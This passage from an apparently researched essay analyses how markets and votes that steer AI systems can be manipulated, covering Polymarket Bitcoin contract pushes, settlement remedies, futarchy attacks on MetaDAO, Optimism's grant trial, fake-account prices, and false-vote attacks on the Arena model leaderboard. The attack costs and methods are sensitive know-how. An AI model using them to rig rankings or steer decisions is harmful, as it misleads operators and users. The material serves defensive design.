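Other people sell the futures to such a trader because they can't recognise the plan. *Cross-product Manipulation in Electricity Markets, Microstructure Models* applies the idea to electricity. The manipulator bets on a rise or a fall with equal probability, and other traders mistake these bets for those of better-informed people. The manipulator expects to lose money on the electricity but earn more than that on the futures.

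Kumar and Seppi found that competition reduces the profit to zero as the number of manipulators grows, although the manipulation still affects liquidity. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) shows that manipulation can leave everyone worse off when traders use such contracts to hedge. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) discusses a case from September 2012 in which India's securities regulator alleged manipulation of the settlement price of single-stock futures.

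A yes-or-no contract sharpens the incentive, because a tiny difference in the asset's price decides whether the contract pays everything or nothing.

### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched the five-minute contract described earlier, which pays out unless Bitcoin falls. The official price comes from Chainlink, which combines data from many exchanges. An attacker doesn't need to trade on all of them, because traders who exploit price gaps keep the exchanges' prices close together. Dai and colleagues found that the price on Binance, the largest exchange, was typically about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from Chainlink's. Bitcoin moved 6.6 basis points in the median window, so a push of a few basis points on Binance could often change the result.

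Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading around five-minute marks before the launch with trading around those marks afterward. They measured net order flow, the difference between what traders bought and what they sold by accepting standing offers. After the launch, net flow in the final ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% larger than before. The increase was 3.9 times as large for contracts that were still close to even (40 to 60 cents with ten seconds left) as for the others. Only about 6% of contracts were that close.

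Within ten seconds of the close, Bitcoin's price reversed about a tenth of its final move in most contracts and a quarter in the near-even ones. A price change should fade when it comes from a burst of uninformed buying rather than from real news.

Dai and colleagues identified individual contracts with a suspected push by dividing the net flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same window. They flagged the tenth of contracts with the highest ratios, or 1,613 of 16,073. Flagged contracts had ratios of at least 16, compared with a median of about 0.9 across all contracts. The measure uses neither Polymarket's prices nor the result. Flagged contracts were more common overnight and at weekends, when a given sum moves Bitcoin's price further.

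The table shows how often the less likely side won when a suspected push favoured it, compared with contracts that weren't flagged.

| Favourite's price ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins, not flagged | Underdog wins, suspected push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

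Any large late order can move Bitcoin and flip some results, whatever the reason for it, so the table shows how much a burst of late trading can change but is weak evidence of motive. The concentration in near-even contracts and the quick reversal are better evidence of intent.

### Who made the money

Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 on them. The 821 wallets mentioned earlier met this test. Their $8.2 million profit came to about $5,100 per flagged contract, and they roughly broke even in other contracts. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged contracts and market makers lost $0.6 million.

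Choosing wallets by their profits guarantees a positive total profit and probably includes some traders who were just lucky. The figures also leave out fees and the cost of moving Bitcoin's price. Dai and colleagues couldn't match Polymarket wallets to Binance accounts, so they haven't shown that the people who held the contracts also placed the Bitcoin orders.

The attack could plausibly have been profitable, though. In flagged contracts with an upward push, traders bought about $1.7 million more Bitcoin than they sold in the last ten seconds. A loss of one basis point on that sum is $170, so an average profit of $5,100 would cover a loss of 30 basis points. That is several times the median five-minute price move.

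Ordinary buyers may lose even when nobody pushes the price. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers can't tell a manipulator's late purchase from an informed one, so they raise their prices less after any late purchase. As a result, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time in their worked example. This caution also makes frequent pushes less effective, so the manipulator attacks only some of the time. A designer who sees no attack on most days therefore can't conclude that the system is safe.

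### Could it have been hedging?

A market maker who has sold contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises can offset the risk of a rise by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases could move the price even if the market maker doesn't intend to manipulate it.

Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, because its value barely responds to Bitcoin. Yet suspected pushes overturned a third of the contracts in which the favourite cost at least 90 cents. But if Bitcoin's remaining movement follows a bell curve, a contract at 90 cents still responds 44% as strongly as one at 50 cents, which weakens the argument. The response drops to about 7% only at 99 cents.

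Their evidence on timing and size is more convincing. Market makers' positions grew steadily through the five minutes, while most of the Bitcoin buying came in a burst at the end. The market makers could have postponed their hedging until then, but in an average flagged contract with an upward push they were short only about 1,350 contracts in total. They could lose at most about $1,400, so hedging doesn't explain $1.7 million of Bitcoin purchases.

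### What happened when Polymarket averaged the price

Bloomberg reported on an early version of the study on 15 July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced a new settlement rule. Polymarket says that from 7 August a 30-second average replaced the single price at the start and end of each five-minute contract. A week later the company lengthened the average to 60 seconds.

A push in the final ten seconds now counts for a sixth as much, so it must be six times as large to have the same effect. If the loss grows with the square of the push's size, the larger push costs 36 times as much.

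Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. After the change, the extra surge of Bitcoin trading in near-even contracts disappeared. In contracts flagged for a suspected push towards the underdog, underdogs beat favourites priced at 90 cents or more 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% afterwards. In unflagged contracts, they won 0.7% of the time before and 2.0% afterwards.

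The profits nearly disappeared too. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets met the test for manipulators and together made $7.4 million in flagged contracts. In the following period, the same group made $8,000 in such contracts, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. Some of this fall would have happened under any rule, because Dai and colleagues had picked the wallets for their earlier profits, which were partly luck. Polymarket also made other changes during these weeks, such as cutting the delay it imposes on traders who accept standing offers in crypto markets from 250 to 50 milliseconds on 17 August. The disappearance of the surge in near-even contracts is stronger evidence for the effect of averaging, because it doesn't depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

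Attackers could have spread their purchases over the whole minute instead. Some trading moved earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in near-even contracts. In the contracts with the largest net flow over the final minute, winning traders gained about $5,700 in total, hardly more than the $5,600 in other contracts.

### Why the fifteen-minute contract was harder to attack

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract also settled on a single price until August, and it was the most heavily traded contract of its kind before the five-minute version arrived. Yet it increased net order flow in the final ten seconds by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal. Dai and colleagues subtracted the pattern at the same clock times before the contract existed, because many trading programs act on the quarter-hour anyway.

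They attribute the difference to the extra time Bitcoin has to move away from its starting price, which makes a push of a given size less likely to matter. By a rough calculation from their model, if 30% of orders come from informed traders, the chance that the price is close enough for a push to decide the result is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 7% after twenty.

A longer window helps an AI system in this way only if new information moves the price away from the threshold. If nobody learns anything about a question for a month, the price can be as close to the threshold at the end as at the start.

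### When the attacker moves the market's own price

The suspected manipulators on Polymarket moved Bitcoin's price to win bets on it. The wholesaler in the port-strike example does the reverse, losing money on bets to gain something outside the market. A designer who borrows Polymarket's remedy has to allow for several differences between the two cases.

On Polymarket, a manipulator's payout was limited by how many contracts other people would sell. The suspected wallets together held about 8,800 contracts at the end of a typical upward push, so they could collect at most $8,800. The benefit from steering an AI system isn't limited by the number of contracts for sale.

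The 60-second average also relied on a very active market. In the median five-minute window, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, so an attacker who tried to hold a false price for a minute would face many other traders. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, about three-quarters of a typical price push remained after a week, so a 60-second average would give little protection there.

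Liquidity can also fall near the deadline. In near-even contracts on Polymarket, the offers close to the current price shrank by about 64% in the final ten seconds, relative to other contracts. Market makers probably feared trading with someone about to decide the result. Attackers who move only the market's own price are less of a threat, because they lose money to market makers on average, but market makers can't tell them from insiders. If depth near the threshold fell by 64%, the ten-point push would cost about $80 instead of $223. An automated market maker doesn't withdraw its offers in this way.

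In some steering markets, a trader can manipulate both the price that the AI system reads and the measurement that settles the bets, so the designer has to protect both. For example, if a market on software patches settles on the number of outages in the final week, a trader can buy contracts to get a patch chosen and then cause or hide outages to make the contracts pay.

### Ending at a random moment

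Dai and colleagues list a random close as a possible remedy but didn't test one. Suppose software picks one second at random from an hour and the AI system uses the price at that second. An attacker who distorts the price for one minute has a 1 in 60 chance of including that second. For an even chance, the attacker would have to hold the false price for half an hour.

Suppose pushing the price to 0.60 and selling everything back costs $4.50 in fees. A one-minute attempt is then profitable only if the changed decision is worth more than about $270. But if nobody corrects the price, the attacker can hold it there for the whole hour for the same $4.50. A random close therefore depends on counter-traders as much as an average does.

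The two rules protect against different attacks. The table gives the chance that a one-minute push from 0.50 to 0.60 at the end of the hour triggers the action.

| Price the AI system uses | Threshold at 0.501 | Threshold at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing price | Certain | Certain |
| 60-minute average | Certain | None |
| Price at a random second | 1 in 60 | 1 in 60 |

The push adds 0.17 points to the average, which is enough to break a near-tie but not to overcome a larger gap. A random close is much safer in a near-tie but leaves a small chance of a large error. That chance matters for a system that makes thousands of decisions, because an attacker can keep trying.

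If a market closes at a random moment, nobody should be able to predict that moment. Some auctions in seventeenth-century England ended when a candle went out. In 1662, Samuel Pepys wrote in his diary that one bidder reliably got in the last bid because he had noticed that the smoke sinks just as the flame dies.

Software can reveal the closing time more simply. If trading stops at the random second, everyone can see whether the market is still open. An attacker can wait until minute 59 and buy only if the market is still open, knowing that it must close within a minute. The market stays open that long only once in 60 times, but the attacker spends nothing on the other 59. Each success then costs about $20, the expected loss from holding the contracts until they settle, compared with about $270 for repeated blind attempts.

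Keeping the market open for the full hour and choosing the closing second afterwards avoids this problem. The Polkadot blockchain used this method when it began auctioning places on its network in 2021. Bidding continued for days, and software then selected the moment at which the auction counted as closed. Everyone, including the people who run the blockchain, must be unable to influence the random number that determines the closing time.

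### Extending the deadline after late activity

Online auctions offer good evidence on extensions. Around 2000, eBay ended its auctions at a fixed time, while Amazon kept an auction open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found much more last-minute bidding on eBay. Experienced bidders also tended to bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon. The two sites differed in other ways, so Roth and Ockenfels later ran a laboratory experiment with Dan Ariely in which they varied the ending rule, and they found that the rule alone was enough to produce the difference in bidding.

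Late bidders on eBay usually wanted the item at a good price, so this evidence concerns timing rather than manipulation. It shows that people stop waiting until the last second when waiting no longer prevents a reply. But a rival bidder has a strong reason to reply because they want the item, whereas a counter-trader who corrects a ten-point push in the b = 1,000 market expects to earn only $20 and must first notice the push. Ten extra minutes help little if nobody is watching the market, so an extension should at least send an alert to regular traders.

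Extensions also let people delay a decision. Suppose any one-point price move in the last ten minutes keeps the market open for another ten minutes. In the b = 1,000 market, such a move requires a trade of about $20, with a fee of 20 cents at 1%. Someone who alternately buys and sells could keep the market open for about $29 a day, which may be cheap if the decision is whether to install an urgent security patch.

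Extending the window only when late trading changes the decision makes stalling more expensive, unless the price is already close to the threshold. A limit on the number of extensions prevents indefinite stalling, but the last permitted extension then has a fixed end, and attackers can snipe there. For that final period, the designer could use the average price or the price at a randomly chosen second.

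### Holding one closing auction

In a closing auction, traders submit orders in advance and the exchange executes them together at the single price that matches the most buyers with sellers. Nasdaq's binary options on the Nasdaq-100 index settle on a value from the exchange's closing auction. Dai and colleagues expect that value to be hard to manipulate because it combines the orders of many participants, but they didn't study it.

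An auction that charges one price for every contract makes a push more expensive even if no additional traders turn up. In the earlier order-book example, an attacker paid $222 for 400 contracts worth $200. In an auction, the attacker pays 60 cents for every contract, or $240 in total. The expected loss rises from $22 to $40 because the attacker overpays by the full ten cents on each contract.

An announced auction also brings occasional traders together. If ten people each look at a market once a day, an attacker can easily find an hour when none of them is there. But when they all submit orders for the same auction, the attacker has to trade against all ten.

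An attacker can still snipe just before the auction, and might submit a large order in the last second or display a misleading one and cancel it. Many stock exchanges therefore publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders beforehand and restrict late cancellations, and some end the order period at a random moment. In a market with very few traders, the auction may attract no orders except the attacker's, so the sponsor would need to fund standing offers to buy and sell.

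## Pricing an attack when the market price picks the action

A failed attack on a decision market can cost almost nothing, because the organiser refunds bets on rejected actions. In an ordinary prediction market, an attacker who moves the price but fails to change the decision still owns the contracts they overpaid for.

### What refunds do to the cost

Under the general formula, an attack pays when p × B > L + A + D, and the attacker bears the expected trading loss L whether or not the attack succeeds. With refunds, the attacker bears L only after a success, so the attack pays when

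B > L + (A + D) / p

Suppose L is $1,000, and accounts, fees and expected penalties come to $50. If the attack has a 50% chance of success, the changed decision must be worth more than $2,100 to the attacker in an ordinary market, but only $1,100 in a decision market, for the attack to be profitable on average. If the chance is 1%, those thresholds rise to $105,000 and $6,000. Refunds are most useful to an attacker who makes many attempts, each with a low chance of success.

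To get a full refund, the attacker must trade only in the market for the action they favour. Someone who bids up patch B and also sells patch A's contracts too cheaply will lose money on A if the company installs A.

Refunds also reduce the reward for correcting a price. In the logarithmic market with b = 1,000, a trader who corrects a ten-point push near 0.50 earns $20 on average if the bets stand. If there is only a 10% chance that the organiser takes the action, the expected reward falls to $2. A trader whose correction leads the organiser to reject the action earns nothing, because the bets are refunded. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* gives this as a reason to stay out of such markets, because even a price that is 30 points too low may not be worth correcting if there is a 50% chance of cancellation.

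According to a comment under *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, some bad proposals must eventually pass, because nobody has a reason to commit money against a proposal that everyone expects to fail. One suggested remedy is a fee of 1% of the money requested. Someone who asks for $1 million would then pay $10,000 per attempt, and would lose money on average if the chance of success were below 1%.

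### Why choosing the top price rewards false bids

Decision markets can reward false bids even from traders who don't care which action is chosen. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest price, a trader can gain by exaggerating how well a worse action would turn out.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the company's servers run for a month without an outage. Patch A trades at 0.60, which is its true chance. Patch B trades at 0.30, but one trader knows that its true chance is 0.50. If the trader raises B to 0.50, the company installs A and cancels the bets on B, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader raises B to 0.61, the company installs B, the worse patch, and the bets stand. With b = 1,000, the trader then earns $62 on average, because most of the price change corrected a real error.

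### Acting at random some of the time

In the usual remedy, which Wang and Pfeiffer simulated, the decision-maker chooses partly at random and scales up the payouts on unlikely actions.

Suppose the company installs the higher-priced patch 95% of the time and the other patch 5% of the time. It multiplies gains and losses by 1/0.95 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The multiplier offsets the chance of cancellation, so a trader's expected profit no longer depends on which patch is ahead. The trader who knows about B now earns $87 on average by raising its price to 0.50, but only $62 by raising it to 0.61. Pushing B into first place therefore costs $25 in expected profit, and an attacker can no longer count on a refund after failing.

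Random choice makes the company install the worse patch once in every 20 decisions. If a month without outages is worth $10,000 and the patches differ by ten percentage points in their chance of achieving one, that costs an average of $50 per decision. The designer must remove any option that could do serious harm before trading starts, because a random choice could select it. The company also has to fund much larger payouts. A market that opens at 0.50 with b = 1,000 normally limits its sponsor's loss to $693, but a multiplier of 20 raises that limit to about $13,900. Traders must also be able to cover losses 20 times as large, which will keep some of them away.

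In one variant, the organiser usually follows the market's recommendation and cancels all bets. In the remaining cases, the organiser chooses an action at random and lets the bets on that action stand. If the organiser chooses randomly between two actions in 10% of decisions, bets on each action stand only 5% of the time. If the stakes stay the same, an attacker whose purchases would normally lose $20 then expects to lose $1. Random choice gives honest traders a better reason to report accurately, but it makes manipulation cheaper unless the organiser also raises the stakes.

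### Paying experts who care about the decision

Othman and Sandholm assumed that experts have no stake in which action the decision maker takes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) dropped that assumption. In its running example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

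Suppose the kickback is $500, the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 50%, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 45%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule with b = 1,000, reporting 51% instead of 45% costs the forecaster an average of $7 but earns the $500 kickback. Boutilier's solution subtracts the forecaster's stake in the chosen action from the score. The mayor deducts $500 whenever she rents the hall, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the mayor's decision and still loses an average of $7 by lying.

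The deduction may drive the forecaster away, especially one who expects the mayor to choose the hall without advice. To guarantee that the forecaster takes part, the mayor may have to add back as much as the full $500. She doesn't need to add anything if the forecaster always prefers the same decision she does. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests match the decision-maker's.

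The rule also requires the mayor to know the stake. If she knows each of the forecaster's stakes only to within a $100 range, and always deducts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most $100 by lying. The scoring rule determines how far the forecaster can profitably shift the report. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 50%, the limit is about 21 points with b = 1,000, but only 7 points with b = 10,000. The penalty needs to be steep only near the threshold, because a small lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation to lie but doesn't remove it.

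The scheme is much harder to run in an open market, because anonymous traders have no reason to reveal their stakes and Boutilier found that the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts. An ordinary scoring-rule market, by contrast, has a fixed maximum loss however many people trade. Boutilier's model is also simpler than a decision market, because the weather can be observed wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, whereas nobody learns how a rejected patch would have performed. The scheme suits an AI system that consults a fixed panel of human or software forecasters whose interests its operator can check.

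### The cost of defending a price

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the same Ethereum forum, calculates how much an attacker pays to hold a price up while others sell at that price. Its examples use pass and fail markets like MetaDAO's, in which a proposal passes if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price.

A proposer asks the organisation for $1 million for consulting work that it doesn't need. The token trades at $1.00 in the fail market, but would really be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed. To win, the proposer must keep the pass price at $1.02 by buying every token that anyone offers to sell at that price. Each one costs four cents more than it is worth, so

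expected loss = (defended price − fair price) × tokens bought

If opponents sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on them and comes out $600,000 ahead. The attack stays profitable until opponents sell 25 million tokens, when the loss of $0.04 per token adds up to $1 million and cancels the gain.

The proposer needs far more money up front than they stand to lose. Buying 10 million tokens at $1.02 takes $10.2 million, which the proposer recovers in full if the proposal fails. If it passes, the proposer holds tokens worth $9.8 million, a loss of $0.4 million. Only someone with a lot of capital or access to a large loan can therefore carry out the attack.

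Twenty-five million tokens may be a large part of the total. If the payment is the only damage, a 2% fall means that all the tokens together were worth $50 million, so opponents would have to sell half of them. More generally, if a payment takes a share x of the organisation's value and proposals need a margin of h to pass, the share of all tokens that opponents must sell is

x / (x + h)

Raising the margin from 2% to 10% would reduce the required share from a half to a sixth. But it would also block every useful proposal that adds less than 10% to the token's value.

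Many opponents of the proposal won't sell, because selling in the pass market means giving up the token if the proposal passes. A holder who thinks the token is worth $1.10, and that the payment would reduce this by 2%, still values it at about $1.08 and won't sell at $1.02. People who own no tokens could help push the price down if the market let them sell short, which means betting that the price will fall. But they would lose money if the proposal turned out better than it looked, so they would limit their bets. The attack works best with a proposal that does only mild harm, because fewer people then have a reason to sell.

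### Whether holders would price in the next attack

A reader of the post who owns tokens in Kleros, the arbitration service, expected holders to resist more strongly than this. If an organisation lets someone take 2%, holders should expect others to try the same, so the token would lose much more than 2%. In a real example the reader gave, someone asked Kleros to hire them at above-market pay for a job it hadn't advertised. The direct cost was perhaps 1% or 2% of the organisation's value, but the reader would have accepted a price 5% to 10% lower for their tokens if the proposal passed.

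If everyone reasoned that way, the attack would cost much more. With a fair pass price of $0.95, the proposer overpays by seven cents per token, so opponents need to sell 14.3 million tokens instead of 25 million. With a fair pass price of $0.90, they need to sell only 8.3 million.

The post's author replied that one bad decision doesn't necessarily cause the next, because the market judges each proposal separately by the same rule. Passing a bad proposal might reveal that the organisation was already weak, and the author accepted that this could lower the pass price and so protect against the attack. But success could attract more defenders as well as more attackers. The author added that holders who lower their valuation don't always sell. A holder who values the token at $1.15 and subtracts 10% still values it at about $1.04, so they keep it when the proposer offers $1.02.

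The reply about reluctant holders seems the stronger of the two because it stands even if the reader is right about the damage. How much it matters depends on how many holders value the token well above its market price, and neither side had data on that. A designer can't safely assume that enough holders will sell because they fear future attacks.

### Attacks that need little or no trading

The formula assumes that the pass price would be too low without the attacker's purchases. A proposer can sometimes raise it by other means.

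One method exploits the difference between what an action causes and what tends to be true when it is taken. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders in a decision market must estimate how well things will go if a policy is approved, rather than how much approval would help. A harmful policy can therefore look beneficial if an organisation adopts it only when already doing well.

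The gatekeeper post shows how a proposer could use this deliberately. Someone requests $600,000 for an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will join it. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if the exchange joins, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 if it doesn't, so on average it loses $280,000. But if traders expect the proposal to pass only after good news about the exchange, they will price the pass token as though the exchange had joined. This raises the price from about $0.99 to $1.02, just enough for the proposal to pass without the proposer buying anything. According to the post, the example overstates the effect because the proposal would sometimes pass without the exchange.

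A threat can work by lowering the fail price instead. Suppose a company that supplies liquidity wants $500,000 to renew a service worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw otherwise. The threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965, so the pass price only has to reach about $0.984 for the renewal to be approved. The token is worth $0.99 if the organisation pays, so the renewal is approved and the organisation overpays by $400,000. Because traders have priced both outcomes correctly, no amount of liquidity would change the result.

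Other proposers discourage opponents from trading, for example by keeping the details of a deal secret. With a secret $750,000 deal, a sceptic who sells a million pass tokens at $1.02 might earn $26,000 if the deal is bad but lose $60,000 if it is good. A sceptic who thinks the deal has a 40% chance of being good expects to lose $8,400, and so doesn't trade, even though they think the deal is probably bad.

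A proposer can also promise useful work and decide later whether to do it. In the post's example, the work costs $180,000 and the organisation pays $300,000 either way. If defending the price without doing the work costs $120,000, the proposer skips the work. If opponents sell enough to raise that cost to $300,000, the proposer does the work, which makes the defended price fair. The proposer's cost is therefore never more than $180,000.

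The post recommends that reviewers reject vague, threatening or optional proposals before trading starts. It concedes that reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's. A designer who adds reviewers should therefore also estimate the cost of bribing or replacing them.

### The attempt on MetaDAO

In the best-known attack on a working futarchy, in early 2024, Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, asked MetaDAO to create 1,500 of its META tokens and sell them to him for $50,000, or $33.33 each. According to Helius' *Futarchy and Governance*, META was then trading at $55 to $60, so the discount was worth between $32,500 and $40,000. Hawkins committed more than $250,000 to raising the pass price, but the proposal still failed.

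In Behind The Screen with Gramajo's *Revolutionizing Governance*, MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, said that as Hawkins bid up the pass price, other traders sold META to him, expecting to buy it back for less if the proposal passed. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Proph3t said that some of the bids were at about twice the token's price at the time. He put the trading volume in each proposal's markets at $100,000 to $500,000, so $250,000 was a very large sum for such a market.

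Hawkins's $250,000 was an outlay rather than a loss, though many accounts say he "spent" it. Anyone who deposited $100 in MetaDAO's system received 100 "pass dollars" and 100 "fail dollars". Hawkins used pass dollars to buy META in the pass market. When the proposal failed, the pass dollars became worthless and he could exchange his fail dollars for the full deposit. He should have lost only small transaction costs on those purchases. If he also traded in the fail market, those trades stood and he could have lost money on them.

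The sum comes from statements by MetaDAO's side, not from published transaction records. According to an undated draft FAQ, apparently from MetaDAO, Hawkins put in "around $250k of his own money". Proph3t told Solana Compass that "that money, or a decent amount of it" went into the pass market. None of these accounts includes a figure for his final loss.

Success would probably have cost Hawkins more than failure. If he had spent the whole $250,000 buying tokens at twice their value, he would have lost about $125,000 to gain a discount worth at most $40,000. He may not have been trying to make money, since the draft FAQ links to an article he wrote about the episode, with a title that describes it as a stress test.

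In his next attempt, *Proposal 8* in February 2024, Hawkins and 0xNallok offered $100,000 for up to 500 META. Hawkins would pay the higher of $200 per token and the average price in the pass market. META was then trading at about $696, so he would have received about 144 tokens at that price. This formula discourages manipulation because a buyer who pushes up the pass price has to pay more for the tokens. The proposal also failed. Under its terms, Hawkins got back the $100,000 but owed $2,000 to the people who had agreed to handle the funds.

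MetaDAO's markets also rejected proposals from larger investors, including a $50,000 purchase by Pantera Capital, which manages about $4 billion. In October 2025, the market rejected a $6 million token sale at a discount of about 30% after more than $878,000 of trading, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. If $6 million was the discounted price, the discount was worth about $2.6 million, roughly three times the trading volume. There is no sign that the buyers tried to manipulate the price.

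These cases show that traders can reject an obviously bad deal even in a small market. But a discount is unusually easy to judge, because anyone can compare the offer with the current price. The gatekeeper post predicts that attackers will do better with vague proposals that do mild harm. A successful attack of that kind might look like an ordinary decision. MetaDAO's draft FAQ acknowledges that anyone with enough capital can pass or block any proposal, and says that unpopular proposals require more capital.

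### Optimism's trial with play money

In 2025, the blockchain project Optimism tested futarchy on real grants. Forecasters predicted how much money users would have deposited in each of 22 projects after 84 days. The five projects with the highest forecasts would each receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. Forecasters traded with play money, so a false bid cost them nothing.

According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. Optimism had first removed 4,122 suspected bots, about 91% of all sign-ups. If the filter had missed about 400 more bots, there would have been nearly as many fake accounts as real forecasters.

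As few as two fake accounts might have been enough to change the market's top five grant candidates. *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, a discussion on the project's forum, includes a comment from a participant who started with 100 play tokens and once hesitated to make a trade because it would have changed the top five. New forecasters received 50 tokens each, so two fake accounts would have had the same starting balance. The organisers used a 24-hour average price to choose the winners, so an attacker had to make the change last. But with free accounts and free tokens, an attacker could keep repeating the trade.

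The final ranking was close enough that a small change in the forecasts could have changed which projects received grants. The projects in fifth and sixth place both had forecasts of $41.2 million, but only the fifth-place project received a grant. The tenth-place project's forecast was just $3.8 million lower.

The forecasts were also far too high. By one commenter's count, the five winners were forecast to attract $239 million in total but attracted about $31 million, an average error of roughly $42 million per project. Rocket Pool, which had the highest forecast, attracted nothing, apparently because people were confused about which deposits would count.

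Manipulation could explain part of the error. Optimism suggests that some forecasters traded strategically to win grants, and a participant complained that teams could easily coordinate to support their own projects. But Optimism also points to the play money and the starting forecast of $50 million, which may have anchored people's estimates. It isn't possible to tell from the trial how much each factor contributed.

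Inflated forecasts didn't necessarily lead to bad choices, because grants depended only on how the projects ranked. The market's five choices attracted about $32.5 million more than the five chosen by Optimism's grants council. Most of that difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, so the difference is weak evidence that the market chose better. For security, the trial mainly shows that a decision market has little protection when traders can't lose anything.

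### When decision-makers stop trusting the price

Manipulation can also do damage by making people ignore accurate prices. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran an experiment in which participants acted as managers and chose a policy after seeing market prices. When there were manipulators in the market, managers made too little use of the information that prices still contained. Suspecting manipulation also made managers trust prices less and choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

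Unlike a program that follows the market price automatically, an operator who can override the price might become suspicious of it. Suppose a company installs a patch only if its chance of success is at least 65%. The market price is an accurate 70%, but the operator distrusts it and averages it with a neutral guess of 50%, getting 60%. The company then rejects a patch it should have installed. Someone who wants to prevent any change could exploit this by making a conspicuous bid for a bad proposal, letting it fail and collecting the refund. The operator might then distrust the market the next time its price is right.

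## Pricing an attack on votes and ratings

Because a false vote risks no stake, the expected trading loss L drops out of the general formula, and an attack on votes or ratings pays when

p × B > A + D

where A is still the cost of accounts and labour and D the expected penalty. Nobody earns money by outvoting a manipulator, as a counter-trader does by correcting a price, so honest votes only dilute false ones.

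### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text new users a code to check that a person with a phone is signing up. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of the daily price of one code on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the research paper behind the index, covers 197 countries.

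Prices also vary by platform. A code for the social network X cost $0.10 on average worldwide, and one for WhatsApp cost $1.02. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that codes for messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet users more strictly, and that X was lax by comparison.

The list price can be well below the price of an account that works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer needs nearly five codes on average for each working account. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

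The chance of getting caught seems to have been low on social media, at least a few years ago. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, researchers paid €168 for 27,309 fake comments, likes, views and shares, and more than 93% were still online four weeks later. If the only penalty is losing the account, a 7% removal rate adds less than 8% to the attacker's bill for accounts. An AI company could face a much larger penalty if its customers learned that it had rigged a ranking. Detection also lowers p, because the operator can delete the false votes and recalculate the result.

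### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's program looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. If one model's score is g points above another's, the formula predicts that it will win a share of their decided contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A model that wins more often than its score predicts moves up until the prediction fits.

Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 decided contests against equally strong opponents. An attacker who adds about 206 false wins raises its share of wins to 51% and its score by seven points, the gap between Google's two leading models in November 2026. A two-point gain takes about 58 false wins. If the model had only 1,000 contests, about 21 false wins would raise its score by seven points. These figures are rough because they assume the opponents' scores stay fixed.

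In reality the scores depend on one another. If a model's closest rival starts losing to a third model, the rival's score falls, and the first model can overtake it without taking part in those contests.

### The first estimates, from 2025

In January 2025, two research groups published simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, then the site's name. Both had warned its operators months earlier, and neither cast false votes on the live site.

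Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, added false votes to a record of 1.67 million real ones. Their attacker recognised the target model's answers with 95% accuracy, voted for or against the model when it appeared, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Change in the target model's rank | False votes | Contests the attacker had to enter |
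|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's summary, moving a leading model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. In its results, that holds for six of the eight one-place moves among the top five models, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125 votes. The lowest-ranked model took far fewer votes to lift four places than the fifth-ranked model did, partly because it had only about 2,400 existing votes to outweigh, compared with 47,700 for the fifth-ranked model.

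The number of votes understates the work, since the target appeared in only about one contest in 65. Huang and colleagues therefore count every contest the attacker enters as an action. If an attack needs N actions and the site allows m per account,

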